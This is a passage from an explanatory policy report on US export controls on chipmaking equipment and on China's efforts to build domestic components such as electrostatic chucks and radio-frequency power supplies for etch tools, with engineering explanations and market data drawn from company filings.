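# Components of chipmaking tools and export controls: how China may replace foreign equipment

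## What a chipmaking tool is made of and how export rules reach its parts

A chipmaking tool is a machine that performs one step of making computer chips on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. The factories that make chips, or fabs, buy most of their tools from a small group of companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Those toolmakers buy many of their components from other specialists, so a single tool may contain a Swiss valve, a German power supply and a Japanese pump. Since 2018 the United States has restricted the sale of chipmaking tools to China, at first to named companies and later, for the most advanced types, to the whole country. China was trying to build its own tools before then, and a 2015 state roadmap set dates for domestic versions of the machines that are hardest to build. Replacing foreign tools and components with domestic ones is usually called indigenisation.

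A country that cannot buy a finished chipmaking machine may still be able to buy or copy its components. Export policymakers need to know how far and how quickly China can advance this way, and whether restricting components as well as machines would hold it back for long.

AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models, are the main reason governments care whether China can replace foreign chipmaking tools. These chips are made in advanced fabs, and a country with few of the chips has less computing power to train models and run them at scale. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from an American think tank, puts China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of what US companies produce, and attributes much of the gap to the controls on tools. Estimates of Chinese output vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional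 panel on competition with China, cited a US government assessment that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, and an outside analysis that put output of one Ascend model alone at 800,000. Even the higher number is under 6 percent of the 14 million AI chips that the committee expected US companies to deploy in the United States that year. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by a former official who had worked on the controls, argued that tools matter because Washington can ration AI chips only for as long as China cannot make them itself. All three sources favour strict controls.

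### The steps in a fab and who sells the tools

Fabs build a chip layer by layer. Deposition tools coat the wafer with a thin film of insulating or conducting material. A lithography tool then projects a circuit pattern onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating that another machine has spread over the film. Etching tools cut the pattern into the film, cleaning tools remove leftover resist and stray particles, and measurement tools check the result before the cycle repeats. An advanced chip needs hundreds of these steps on dozens of different machines, and equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the $10 billion to $20 billion cost of a new fab, according to IAPS. Lam Research's *2025 10-K* (2025), the annual report of a large American toolmaker, notes that one particle on a critical part of a chip can ruin the chip, so fabs clean their wafers repeatedly between other steps.

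Lithography largely determines how fine the pattern can be. The industry names each generation of chip technology, or node, in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines do most of the lithography, and extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light of a far shorter wavelength, print the finest layers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells EUV machines, at up to nearly $400 million each, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. Less famous machines can be just as hard to do without. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* found, using data from about 2021, that two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, supplied 96 percent of the machines that coat wafers with photoresist.

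Five toolmakers hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to the House Select Committee. ASML makes lithography machines. Applied Materials, an American company, sells in most segments except lithography. Two other American companies are more specialized: Lam Research concentrates on etching, deposition and cleaning, and KLA on measurement and inspection. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with Lam across most of Lam's range and also makes coating machines. Chinese customers paid these five companies $38 billion in their 2024 financial years, 39 percent of their combined revenue, so China was evidently still their largest market despite controls on the most advanced tools.

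National market shares differ sharply from one chipmaking step to another. In 2024 American firms took 59 percent of world revenue from dry etching (etching with gas or plasma instead of liquid), Japanese firms 29 percent and Chinese firms 11 percent, according to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that analysed company-reported sales. In deposition the American share was 61 percent and the Chinese share 7 percent, up from 2 percent in 2019. In lithography the Netherlands had 79 percent and Japan 17 percent, leaving at most 4 percent for all other countries. Companies can gain market share by selling older kinds of tool, and in atomic layer deposition, the most demanding branch of deposition, Chinese firms had less than 1 percent. Naura, a Beijing toolmaker, still came sixth in the world by 2024 revenue in a Chinese research firm's ranking, reported in the Flanders-China Chamber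 of Commerce's *China's Naura climbs up the ranks of the world's chipmaking equipment suppliers* (2025).

### A plasma etch tool, part by part

A plasma etch tool is a good example to examine part by part because deposition tools and other vacuum machines use many of the same components.

A robot arm takes a wafer from the load lock, a small antechamber that keeps air out of the rest of the machine as wafers enter and leave, and places it in the process chamber. There an electrostatic chuck, a plate that grips by electric force, holds the wafer flat and controls its temperature. Pumps have already emptied the chamber of air. Gas lines feed in a measured mixture, such as chlorine or carbon tetrafluoride, often with some argon. A radio-frequency power supply energises the gas until part of it breaks up into ions and reactive fragments, forming a plasma. A second power supply, the bias, draws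 the ions down onto the wafer, where the ions and fragments together remove the material that the photoresist leaves exposed. A valve between the chamber and the pump holds the pressure steady while waste gas leaves. An optical detector picks up the change in the plasma's light when the etch reaches the next layer, and the control electronics end the step.

A rival that had every part of a plasma etcher would still have to find settings that work for each film. Lam Research's *Introduction to Plasma Etching* (2017), a university lecture, lists the settings an engineer can vary: the choice and proportions of the gases, the pressure, the etch time, the timing of power and gas pulses, and several adjustments for evenness across the wafer. Some gases attack the film, others protect the side walls of the trench, and argon or helium dilutes the mixture and steadies the plasma. According to the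 lecture, development takes a long time because there are so many possible combinations.

Listings for second-hand chipmaking tools help show who makes the parts, because sellers itemise them. Openbare Verkopen's *Technical Spec for Etch tool* (2024), a parts list from an auction site, describes an older Lam metal etcher for 200-millimetre wafers. Its three radio-frequency generators came from Trumpf, its high-vacuum pump from Alcatel and its pressure-control valve from VAT. Lam did not make the temperature controller either. The chuck and the optical detector carry Lam part numbers, which show that Lam specified them, though it may have paid a subcontractor to do the machining. MIT's list of its laboratory etchers includes a Samco machine with pumps from three companies on one small vacuum system.

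Recent company filings describe the same division of labour at industrial scale. Applied Materials says in its annual report for fiscal 2025 that it mainly assembles, integrates and tests parts, some proprietary and some commercially available, and that it has only one qualified supplier for some key parts. According to Ichor Holdings' *Form 10-K* (2026), most toolmakers outsource all or part of their gas delivery systems to a few specialists, including Ichor, whose largest customers are Lam, Applied Materials and ASML. A gas line contains mass flow controllers, regulators, pressure sensors, valves and its own electronics, and a fault or a corroded surface in any of them lowers the share of good chips on the wafer.

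Toolmakers can outsource more than single parts. Ultra Clean Holdings' *Form 10-K* (2026) lists wafer-handling robots and whole process modules among the American supplier's products. A process module comprises the frame, the chamber, the gas delivery and the surrounding electronics. The filing also names customers' own manufacturing departments as competitors, so what toolmakers make and what they buy shifts with cost and convenience. Toolmakers tend to keep the design of the chamber and plasma source, the specification of parts that touch the process most closely, the software, and the accumulated knowledge of settings. Mattson's *Plasma Etch*, a product page from a smaller toolmaker, advertises the shield in its plasma source as patented and emphasizes a chuck with several temperature zones, which suggests that such a firm sees its edge in these parts.

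### The integrator's route

Because tools are built this way, a new toolmaker can buy proven components from the suppliers that serve its foreign rivals, without first mastering vacuum pumps, power electronics and precision ceramics. It can concentrate on the chamber and the process, offer customers a working tool, and later replace the foreign components one at a time with domestic ones. CSET made the first part of this argument in 2021, writing that toolmakers often buy complex components and assemble them, and that a Chinese firm able to import these components avoids many years of development.

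The order matters because a fault is easier to trace when few parts are new. If an etcher gives uneven results and 29 of its 30 parts have a long record in other machines, engineers have a good idea where to look. A tool already at work in a fab also produces the data and revenue needed for improvement. CSET listed feedback from fabs as one of five things that could speed up China's progress, along with components, subsidies, copied designs and the know-how of engineers returning from foreign firms. Chinese toolmakers at the time struggled to find fabs willing to give them feedback.

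Each replacement must first be qualified, which means months or years of testing before a fab accepts a new tool for production or a toolmaker accepts a new component. Ultra Clean describes a lengthy process in which customers inspect its plants and audit its engineering, documentation and quality control. Incumbent suppliers also get involved early. Ichor tries to join a customer's project at the design stage, and in many cases is then the only supplier when the tool first goes on sale. A domestic component may therefore perform well in a laboratory long before it replaces an imported one.

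Some components are hardly for sale. Carl Zeiss SMT, a German company, is ASML's only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics, and a Chinese competitor cannot buy those optics off the shelf. The House Select Committee quotes ASML's warning that it would effectively have to stop doing business without Zeiss. Such parts are chokepoint components, meaning that China cannot yet make them at the needed quality and volume and few foreign firms supply them. The integrator's route should work best where few parts are chokepoints. The market shares in etching and lithography fit that expectation but do not prove it, because lithography is also harder in other ways.

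A toolmaker that replaces components one at a time also remains exposed to supply cutoffs until it has finished. If foreign suppliers stop delivering halfway through, the firm must replace all the remaining components at once and can't test each change separately.

Slightly less reliable parts can make a tool much less reliable. An imaginary tool has 30 parts and stops whenever any one of them stops. If each part works 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the tool is available 0.99³⁰ of the time, or about 74 percent. If each part works 99.9 percent of the time, availability rises to 97 percent. Replacing one of these better parts with a domestic version that works 90 percent of the time lowers availability to 87 percent. Replacing ten of them with versions that work 99 percent of the time lowers it to 89 percent. The numbers are invented and the model is crude. For instance,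 parts in a stopped machine do not usually go on failing, and allowing for that raises the first result from 74 to about 77 percent. Even so, components that look nearly as good as the imports can make a tool that a fab does not want, and so can a single bad component when the other 29 are good.

Downtime is also easier to notice than lower yield. If a flow controller drifts slightly out of calibration, the tool keeps running but produces wafers with fewer good chips, and the fab may not find out until several steps later.

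### The export rules and how they reach components

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. An exporter whose sale falls under a control must apply for a licence, which BIS can grant or refuse.

The Entity List names organisations that may not receive items under US jurisdiction without a licence. BIS does grant some of these licences, so listing does not cut off all supply. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the list since December 2020, under a policy that was lenient for older technology. Company records obtained by the House Select Committee show that one toolmaker filed 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. BIS approved 110 and refused 22, and the rest were pending or had been returned without a decision.

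A country-wide control requires a licence for every buyer in a country. The United States applies such controls to China for more than three dozen types of advanced tool. They are harder to get round than restrictions on named companies. Lam's sales to Chinese firms under US restrictions at the time of sale fell from 29 to 7 percent of its China revenue between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, the share from firms that were under restrictions by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 percent. Business had moved to newer companies that Washington had not yet listed, which a country-wide control would also have covered. The committee did not allege that any of this broke the law.

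Many of the rules depend on what counts as an advanced chip. The American threshold for logic chips, which include AI processors, is the 16/14-nanometre node or smaller. For DRAM, the working memory of computers, it is roughly 18 nanometres or smaller. For NAND flash, which stores data in stacked layers, the House Select Committee gives 128 layers or more, while McGuire gives 144. Equipment is harder to classify than chips because many tools, and many of the pumps and valves inside them, work equally well for making advanced and less advanced chips.

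US export rules can also apply to goods made elsewhere. One test is the de minimis threshold, the share of controlled American content above which a foreign-made good falls under the rules. For most goods bound for China, the threshold is 25 percent by value. Under this test, a foreign power supply worth $20,000 is covered if it contains $6,000 of controlled American electronics, but not if it contains $3,000. For some chipmaking equipment, the US government has cut the threshold to zero.

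Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over goods that are made abroad with American technology, or that contain chips made with it, even if no component came from America. Practically every chipmaking tool contains a chip, and fabs cannot make advanced chips without American equipment, so McGuire considers the version of the rule BIS adopted for chipmaking tools in 2024 almost impossible to design around.

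Export controls can apply to a component in several ways. A component specially designed for a tool under a country-wide control needs a licence for sale to any Chinese buyer. An ordinary component needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List, as most of the larger Chinese toolmakers are. A sale can also require a licence because of its purpose, since developing chipmaking tools in China is a restricted use. Together, these rules restrict a broad range of sales by American suppliers.

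American export rules have a much narrower reach over suppliers in other countries. The 2024 version of the foreign direct product rule exempts goods from 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. The MATCH Act, a bill pending in Congress, targets the differences between those controls and the American ones. The exemption matters more for components than for finished tools, because Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of tool subsystems, and toolmakers often design their machines to accept competing parts from several vendors. A Chinese firm that loses its American supplier of pumps or power supplies may therefore be able to switch to a Japanese one, though it would have to qualify the new parts.

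## Electrostatic chucks

An electrostatic chuck, which looks like a plain ceramic disk, has to hold and cool a wafer under plasma in the near-vacuum of an etcher, then release it without damage. Japanese companies make most of the world's supply, and at the end of 2025 the best-documented Chinese maker was still shipping chucks only in small batches. A Chinese toolmaker on the integrator's route will therefore probably replace foreign chucks later than most other foreign parts.

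### How a chuck grips, cools and releases a wafer

The ceramic plate contains one or more thin metal electrodes and sits on a metal base with channels for coolant. A robot sets the wafer on pins that stick up through the plate, which then lower it onto the ceramic. The tool applies a high voltage to the electrodes. Opposite charge gathers on the underside of the wafer, and the attraction holds the wafer against the plate.

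A monopolar chuck has a single electrode, so it relies on the plasma to charge the wafer by connecting the wafer electrically to the chamber walls. A bipolar chuck has two electrodes at opposite voltages, so it can grip a wafer before the plasma starts.

The grip alone does not cool the wafer enough, because even two very flat surfaces touch only at scattered high points, and in a vacuum there is no air to carry heat across the spaces between them. The tool therefore feeds helium into the gap to carry heat from the wafer to the ceramic. The ceramic conducts the heat to the base, and the coolant takes it away. According to the patent *Electrostatic chuck usable in high density plasma*, the right helium pressure depends on how much heat the plasma delivers, how hot the wafer may get and how cool the chuck stays. It is typically 5 to 30 torr, or 0.7 to 4 kilopascals.

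The gas beneath the wafer pushes up with a pressure of four kilopascals, 4 percent of atmospheric pressure, and there is almost no gas above to counter it. Over a 300-millimetre wafer, this adds up to about 280 newtons, the weight of 29 kilograms, while the wafer itself weighs about 130 grams. The electrostatic force has to overcome this upward force, a balance that COMSOL, an engineering software company, uses to demonstrate how chucks work. Suction would not work in an etcher because a suction plate relies on the surrounding gas to press the wafer down, and an etch chamber contains too little gas.

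Enigmatic Consulting's *HDP Reactor Implementation Issues*, a technical guide to plasma reactors, explains that a flat wafer on a flat chuck forms such a good seal that helium from a single hole stays near the hole. Makers therefore cut channels into the chuck's surface to spread the helium.

To release the wafer, the tool shuts off the helium and the voltage, and pins lift the wafer for the robot. Some charge can remain and hold the wafer down, in which case the pins can crack it. Some tools apply a second voltage to cancel the leftover charge, or use a little helium to ease the wafer off. The wafer can also rub against the ceramic as it flattens. *Substrate chucking and dechucking methods* (Boyd, Gopalan and colleagues, 2021), a patent assigned to Applied Materials, describes a way to reduce the resulting scratches, in which the tool raises voltage and helium pressure together when it clamps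 the wafer and lowers them together when it releases it. A firm that copied the plate exactly would still have to work out such sequences for its own machine.

### Coulomb and Johnsen-Rahbek chucks

Chucks come in two types, which differ in how well the ceramic conducts electricity. In a Coulomb chuck, the ceramic is an insulator, so charge stays on the electrode and the force acts across the full thickness of the ceramic above it. In a Johnsen-Rahbek chuck, the ceramic conducts slightly, so charge moves to its surface, a tiny gap away from the wafer. *Electrostatic chuck*, a page by Matsusada, which makes high-voltage power supplies, describes this type as having a small leakage current and a powerful grip. The ceramic can also be thicker, because its thickness doesn't separate the charges.

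The drawback of a Johnsen-Rahbek chuck is that its charge, which moves slowly into place, also leaves slowly. It may need about a second to discharge, while a Coulomb chuck can discharge in well under a millisecond. Qin and McTeer found that Johnsen-Rahbek chucks are also more sensitive to the wafer, including its doping and any insulating film on its back. Such a film can weaken the grip and delay the release. A toolmaker that switches between the two types therefore has to test the new chuck with its customers' wafers. Coulomb chucks brought in 69 percent of chuck revenue in 2023, according to the market report *全球靜電吸盤市場*.

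The pressure of a Coulomb chuck follows from a short formula:

P = (ε0/2) · (V / (d/εr + g))²

P is the clamping pressure in pascals, and V is the voltage between the electrode and the wafer. d is the thickness of the ceramic above the electrode and g is the gap between the ceramic and the wafer, both in metres. The relative permittivity εr measures how much the ceramic weakens an electric field inside it, and is about 9 for alumina (aluminium oxide). The constant ε0 is the permittivity of empty space, 8.85 × 10⁻¹² farads per metre.

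Because the ceramic weakens the field, a layer of thickness d is equivalent to an empty gap of thickness d/εr. Adding the real gap g gives an effective distance of d/εr + g. The field in the gap is the voltage divided by this distance, and the pressure is ε0/2 times the square of the field.

For one electrode at 1,000 volts, a 100-micrometre ceramic layer and a 1-micrometre gap, the effective distance is 100/9 + 1, or 12.1 micrometres. The field is then 83 million volts per metre and the pressure about 30 kilopascals. A 300-micrometre layer raises the effective distance to 34.3 micrometres and lowers the pressure to 3.8 kilopascals. The table compares the pressures in these and a few other cases with helium at 4 kilopascals, the top of the typical range.

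| Ceramic layer (micrometres) | Gap (micrometres) | Clamping pressure (kPa) | Left after 4 kPa of helium (kPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 30 | 26 |
| 110 | 1 | 25 | 21 |
| 100 | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| 300 | 1 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

The thicker chuck could not hold its wafer at full helium pressure. It could still work with less helium, but the wafer would run hotter. Raising the voltage to about 2,800 volts would restore the 30 kilopascals, if the power supply, the wiring and the seals around it could withstand it. Enigmatic Consulting's example, in which about 500 volts balances 10 torr of helium, falls between the two chucks. In this formula, it corresponds to an alumina layer of about 250 micrometres.

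Flatness matters more than thickness because one micrometre of gap between the chuck and the wafer weakens the grip as much as nine micrometres of ceramic. A shallow dip, a bowed wafer or a trapped particle therefore weakens the grip around it. A wider gap also changes how well the helium carries heat, so the wafer there settles at a different temperature from the rest. Very thin ceramic would strengthen the grip, but it is more likely to break down electrically at the same voltage. The formula treats the chuck and wafer as smooth parallel plates, so real chucks will deviate from these figures, but engineers still have to balance grip against the risk of breakdown.

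### How makers build them

Suzhou Kematek (珂玛科技) is a Chinese ceramics company that makes chucks and the heated plates that hold wafers in deposition tools. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists the production steps as powder preparation, forming, machining before firing, sintering, precision machining, inspection and surface treatment. Kematek's etch chucks are alumina, and its deposition chucks are alumina or aluminium nitride, which conducts heat better.

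Sintering means heating compacted powder until the grains fuse, without melting it. Beforehand, the maker typically lays metal electrodes between layers of unfired ceramic, so that plate and electrodes become one piece in the furnace. The plate shrinks as it fires, often by 15 to 20 percent in each direction. It has to shrink evenly, and the metal has to shrink with it without tearing or cracking the ceramic.

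If it does not, the electrode comes out slightly bowed. Lapping, or grinding the surface against a flat plate with fine abrasive, can level the top of the chuck but cannot straighten an electrode inside it, so measuring only the surface would not reveal the bow. If the electrode is 20 micrometres lower at the edge than in the middle, the ceramic above it could be 100 micrometres thick in the middle and 120 at the edge after lapping. In the example above, the pressure would then fall from 30 kilopascals in the middle to 22 at the edge.

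A more advanced chuck also contains several heaters, each warming its own zone. Temperature affects how fast a film etches, so an engineer can adjust the zones separately to even out the result where the film's thickness varies. Kematek says the main difficulties of its multi-zone design are the internal connections and keeping the heaters' resistance stable. Every zone needs wiring that doesn't disturb the clamping electrode, and a heater whose resistance drifts in the furnace will run hotter or cooler than its neighbours at the same setting.

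The maker then bonds the ceramic to the metal base. The metal expands more than the ceramic when heated, so the joint must flex slightly while still conducting heat evenly. A bubble in the joint would leave a warm spot on the wafer. The maker then laps the ceramic one last time, patterns the contact surface, cleans the chuck and runs electrical tests.

A rival can learn much of this from patents and from taking a chuck apart. The know-how that is hard to write down probably lies in the powder mix, the firing schedule, the match between ceramic and metal, and the bond. A finished chuck shows the result of these steps, but not the temperatures and mixtures that failed. Final lapping is easier to check, because the maker can measure the surface and try again while enough ceramic remains. Kematek's research projects also suggest that the ceramic is hard to get right. In the 2025 report, the company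 was still developing alumina with fewer defects, for longer-lasting parts, and a porous ceramic that lets gas flow through a chuck.

Requirements are tighter still in lithography, where chucks flatten wafers and masks. *Analysis of Coulomb and Johnsen-Rahbek Electrostatic Chuck Performance for EUV Lithography* cites an industry standard under which the highest and lowest points on the surface of a chuck for EUV masks may differ by no more than 50 nanometres, a twentieth of the gap in the worked example. A company that can supply etch chucks would therefore still need to improve its products substantially to supply chucks for EUV machines.

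### Wear, replacement and refurbishment

Chucks wear out because wafers rub on them and plasma and cleaning gases attack exposed ceramic. According to *Electrostatic Chuck Technology*, a paper by Liu, Rybczynski and colleagues from the American supplier Entegris, the contact surface must shed few particles and little metal, drain away charge, conduct heat, resist corrosion and wear, and stick firmly to the ceramic underneath. A worn surface can let helium leak past the edge of the wafer, or leave a wafer stuck because charge no longer drains properly. Inside the chuck, the thin ceramic layer can break down electrically, a heater can burn out, and repeated heating and cooling can crack the plate or loosen the bond.

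Fabs therefore replace chucks regularly. Kematek lists them among the ceramic parts in imported tools that need periodic replacement, and reports that fabs in China are looking for substitutes because the original suppliers might restrict or stop sales. There are few public figures on how long a chuck lasts, which depends on the gases, the temperature, the hours of plasma and how many particles the fab will tolerate. A cut-off of chucks would eventually affect foreign tools already running in Chinese fabs, as well as new Chinese tools.

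Refurbishment can postpone the problem for some chucks. A workshop can clean a worn surface, lap it flat, restore its pattern or coating, and in some designs attach the ceramic to a new base. But each lapping removes insulation. In the worked example, removing 10 micrometres from a 100-micrometre layer raises the clamping pressure by about a fifth and the electric field inside the ceramic by about a tenth, which brings the chuck closer to electrical breakdown. The fab would have to adjust the voltage and test the chuck again. If the ceramic plate cracks or the electrode inside it breaks, the plate usually has to be replaced.

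Chinese companies already do related work. Chongqing Genori Technology's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股意向书* (2026), a prospectus for a stock market listing, describes spray-coating worn parts, anodizing and precision cleaning for etch and deposition chamber components in the chip and display industries. Kematek offers similar services for display factories. These skills would help with resurfacing a chuck, but restoring a plate with electrodes 100 micrometres below its surface is harder than recoating a plain ring. It is unclear how many chucks Chinese workshops refurbish.

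### Who makes them

*Critical Subsystems Ceramic Electrostatic Chucks on the Platform* (2022), a summary by the research firm TechInsights, forecast ceramic chuck sales of $1.1 billion for 2022 and more than $1.8 billion for 2027. It listed NGK Insulators, Shinko, TOTO and Kyocera, all Japanese, as the largest makers.

QYResearch's market report *陶瓷靜電吸盤的全球市場(2024年)* (2024) puts the global market for ceramic electrostatic chucks at $1.14 billion in 2023, with 59 percent going to the top three makers. It attributes $961 million (84 percent) to Japan and $120 million (10 percent) to the United States, which leaves about 5 percent for all other countries. QYResearch calls these figures the sizes of the Japanese and American markets, but they make more sense as sales by makers based in each country, because chipmaking is not nearly that concentrated in Japan. Besides the Japanese firms, the report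 lists the American firms Entegris and Technetics and the South Korean firm MiCo.

Toolmakers supply chucks too. *全球靜電吸盤市場* lists Applied Materials and Lam Research among the leading companies and puts the top five suppliers' share of 2023 revenue at 93 percent. Its figures imply a total market of about $1.7 billion, about 50 percent more than the estimates for ceramic chucks alone. Part of the difference may come from including complete assemblies that toolmakers build around other firms' ceramic plates, in which case some plates would be counted twice.

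The sources also disagree about which company is the world's largest chuck supplier. Kematek ranks Niterra first, ahead of Kyocera and others, while TechInsights leaves Niterra out of its top four. Niterra, formerly NGK Spark Plug, is a different company from NGK Insulators, which according to Kematek makes more than half of the world's ceramic heaters for deposition tools. Both rankings put a Japanese company first, so Chinese buyers' access to good chucks depends mostly on Japan's export policy.

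### Kematek and U-Precision

Kematek, a Chinese chuck maker, gives unusually detailed information in its *2024 年年度报告* (2025) and its report for the following year. By the end of 2024, it had made just over ten chucks and delivered just over ten. By then, a customer identified only as Company B had approved two of its monopolar designs. One is for etchers that process 200-millimetre wafers, and the other is for 300-millimetre etchers of both main plasma types, inductively and capacitively coupled. Kematek described both designs as in mass production in the 2024 report, but as in small-scale mass production in the 2025 report.

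Ten chucks is a tiny number. Prices vary and are mostly private, but even if the average ceramic chuck cost as much as $100,000, sales of $1.14 billion would mean more than 11,000 chucks a year.

The multi-zone chuck progressed slowly in 2025. Kematek wrote in its 2024 report that a chuck with multi-zone heating was about to go to Company B for testing. A year later, the company had finished developing a 300-millimetre version and delivered it for testing, but did not report any customer approval. It gave no total for all its chucks at the end of 2025, writing only that it had shipped small batches.

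Kematek doesn't say which nodes its approved chucks can serve. Wafer size is a weak guide to the node, because 200-millimetre fabs mostly make older kinds of chip but 300-millimetre fabs make everything from mature chips to the most advanced. The company presents its multi-zone chuck as its way into etching for more advanced chips. That suggests the monopolar chucks are used mainly in less demanding steps, though Kematek doesn't say so explicitly.

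Ceramic heaters show how quickly this could change. They share many manufacturing steps with chucks, and some include an electrostatic grip. Kematek joined a state research programme in 2016 and was responsible for its project on heaters for deposition tools. The company's combined revenue from heaters, chucks and a set of silicon carbide furnace parts was only 32 million yuan in 2023. It rose to 291 million in 2024, when a Chinese fab was using Kematek's heaters in volume, and 323 million in 2025. Kematek had made more than 700 heaters by the end of 2024 and more than 1,800 a year later. Its heater customers include the Chinese toolmakers Naura, AMEC and Piotech.

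So a component can spend years in development and then reach volume production within about a year of a large customer accepting it. Chucks could follow the same path, and part of the factory space is ready. Kematek built its new Suzhou plant for both heaters and chucks, and in April 2026 it raised 750 million yuan in convertible bonds, partly to expand production of these parts. But the plant's reported capacity of nearly 200 plates a month is for heaters. An etch chuck also has to withstand direct exposure to plasma and release its wafer cleanly thousands of times, so success with heaters does not show that Kematek can make multi-zone chucks at the same quality and volume.

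China appears to depend more on foreign suppliers for chucks than for advanced structural ceramics as a whole. Kematek cites estimates by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that Chinese makers supplied about 25 percent of the country's advanced structural ceramics in 2023, up from about 5 percent in 2015. That category also covers ceramics for batteries and other industries. Kematek says the domestic share is still low in fab equipment, and lists chucks among the parts for which China most needs a domestic supplier. Kematek has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its delivery figures support it.

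Beijing U-Precision (Huazhuo Jingke in Chinese) also makes ceramic chucks. The company grew out of Tsinghua University and is best known for wafer stages, the fast-moving tables that carry wafers inside lithography machines. It is harder to establish how many chucks it ships and for which etchers. It buys ceramic heaters from Kematek, so evidently not every chuck maker makes its own heaters.

### What a Chinese etch toolmaker can do

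A Chinese toolmaker that buys its chucks still has to design much of each one with the supplier, because the helium holes, heater zones and electrical connections must fit the machine. A Japanese supplier with decades of experience can tell the toolmaker which designs tend to crack or leak, and that advice may be as valuable as the chuck itself. Each machine sold will also need replacement chucks, so the toolmaker depends on the supplier long after delivery.

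A domestic chuck is a realistic choice for some machines. The toolmaker can begin with a monopolar chuck in an etch step that tolerates small differences in temperature. If the machine has several chambers, the toolmaker can put the domestic chuck in one and imported chucks in the others, run the same wafers through all of them, and compare the results. Some differences will disappear once engineers adjust the voltage, the helium or the gas mixture. Others will reduce the fab's yield of good chips. For the most demanding steps, the toolmaker would want a multi-zone chuck, which Kematek still had in testing at the end of 2025.

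A toolmaker that cannot get electrostatic chucks could return to mechanical clamps, which hold the wafer by its edge. The patent *Electrostatic chuck for high power plasma processing* presents electrostatic chucks as a remedy for the uneven thermal contact of mechanical ones. A wafer held only at its edge bulges in the middle when helium pushes from below. The clamp also covers part of the wafer and can shed particles. A machine with mechanical clamps might still be adequate for some older chips, but few fabs would want it for fine patterns if they could get anything better.

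Chinese toolmakers and fabs can stockpile electrostatic chucks before a cut-off. For example, a fab with 300 etch chambers whose chucks last two years on average needs 150 replacements a year, so a stock of 300 would last two years. New machines would draw on the same supply, and finished chucks would not fit a redesigned chamber. The sponsors of the MATCH Act want both the United States and Japan to stop selling China a list of components that includes electrostatic chucks. If both countries did so, the time Chinese makers had to catch up would depend largely on these stocks and on the refurbishment of worn chucks.

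## Radio-frequency power supplies, vacuum parts and gas controllers

Chinese companies have got further with radio-frequency power supplies than with electrostatic chucks. Their share of China's chipmaking market for these power supplies was slightly less than 12 percent in 2024, up from less than 7 percent in 2023. In vacuum and gas parts, Chinese firms already compete on price for the simpler products, but Japanese, European and American firms still make most of the demanding ones.

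### How a generator keeps a plasma going

The generator turns mains electricity into a rapidly alternating current, most often at 13.56 megahertz, a frequency reserved for industrial use. In the chamber, the current creates an electric field that accelerates loose electrons. These hit gas molecules and knock out more electrons, which replace those lost to the chamber walls. In many etchers, the main generator mostly determines how dense the plasma is, while the bias supply mostly determines how hard the ions strike. In a deposition tool, the plasma breaks up gases so that they form a film at a lower temperature than heat alone would require.

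The power reaches the chamber through a cable designed for a load of 50 ohms. Impedance, measured in ohms, is how strongly a circuit opposes alternating current, and a plasma's impedance is rarely 50 ohms. Part of the wave therefore bounces back towards the generator. The reflection coefficient Γ is the voltage of the reflected wave divided by that of the incoming wave:

Γ = (Z_L − Z_0) / (Z_L + Z_0)

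Z_L is the impedance of the load and Z_0 is that of the cable. The reflected share of the power is the square of Γ's magnitude. A purely resistive load of 25 ohms gives Γ = −25/75, or −1/3, so a ninth of the power (11 percent) comes back. A 5-ohm load gives Γ = −45/55, or about −0.82, so 67 percent comes back. To deliver 1,000 watts to that load, the generator would have to send out about 3,000 watts and withstand the 2,000 that come back.

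Toolmakers avoid this by putting a matching network, or match, between the cable and the chamber. It contains capacitors and inductors, which store and release energy within each cycle but consume almost none. For the 5-ohm load at 13.56 megahertz, an inductor of 0.18 microhenries in series with the plasma and a capacitor of 700 picofarads across the line would bring the total load on the generator to 50 ohms and eliminate the reflection. A real plasma also behaves partly like a capacitor, and the match has to cancel that effect.

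At 3,000 watts, about 8 amperes flow in the 50-ohm cable but 24 in the 5-ohm load. Because of these large currents, matches often use capacitors with a vacuum between the plates, which withstand high voltages and lose little power as heat. Shenzhen Hengyunchang (恒运昌) is the largest Chinese maker of these power supplies. Its draft prospectus for a stock market listing, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), lists among its purchases a vacuum capacitor that can be adjusted between 100 and 1,000 picofarads and carries up to 94 amperes.

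### Retuning and pulsing

A match set correctly at the start of a process step can be wrong moments later, because changes in power, gas flow or pressure alter the plasma's impedance. The impedance can also change when the etch reaches a new film. If the resistance in the example rose from 5 to 10 ohms and the match stayed as it was, 11 percent of the power would be reflected. Etching or film growth would slow until the match adjusted.

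Small motors can turn the adjustable capacitors, which takes up to about a second in one Hengyunchang match, according to a customer's certificate. The generator can also shift its frequency slightly, which changes the effect of every capacitor and inductor in the match without moving anything. Hengyunchang says its newer generators do this in under 10 milliseconds. A one-second adjustment takes up a fifth of a five-second step, while a 10-millisecond adjustment takes up 0.2 percent.

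Advanced processes also switch the power on and off, or between levels, thousands of times a second. Pulsing lets engineers control the ions' energy and allows charge to drain from the wafer between bursts. This matters most in deep, narrow holes, where charge on the walls can deflect ions before they reach the bottom. Flash memory with many layers needs holes about 70 times as deep as they are wide.

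Each pulse changes the plasma, so the power supply has to adjust within microseconds. At 10,000 pulses a second, with the power on half the time, each burst lasts 50 microseconds. Hengyunchang says its second-generation generators take at most 10 microseconds to reach full power, a fifth of the burst, and its third-generation generators take at most 2.5 microseconds, a twentieth.

### The foreign suppliers and their lead

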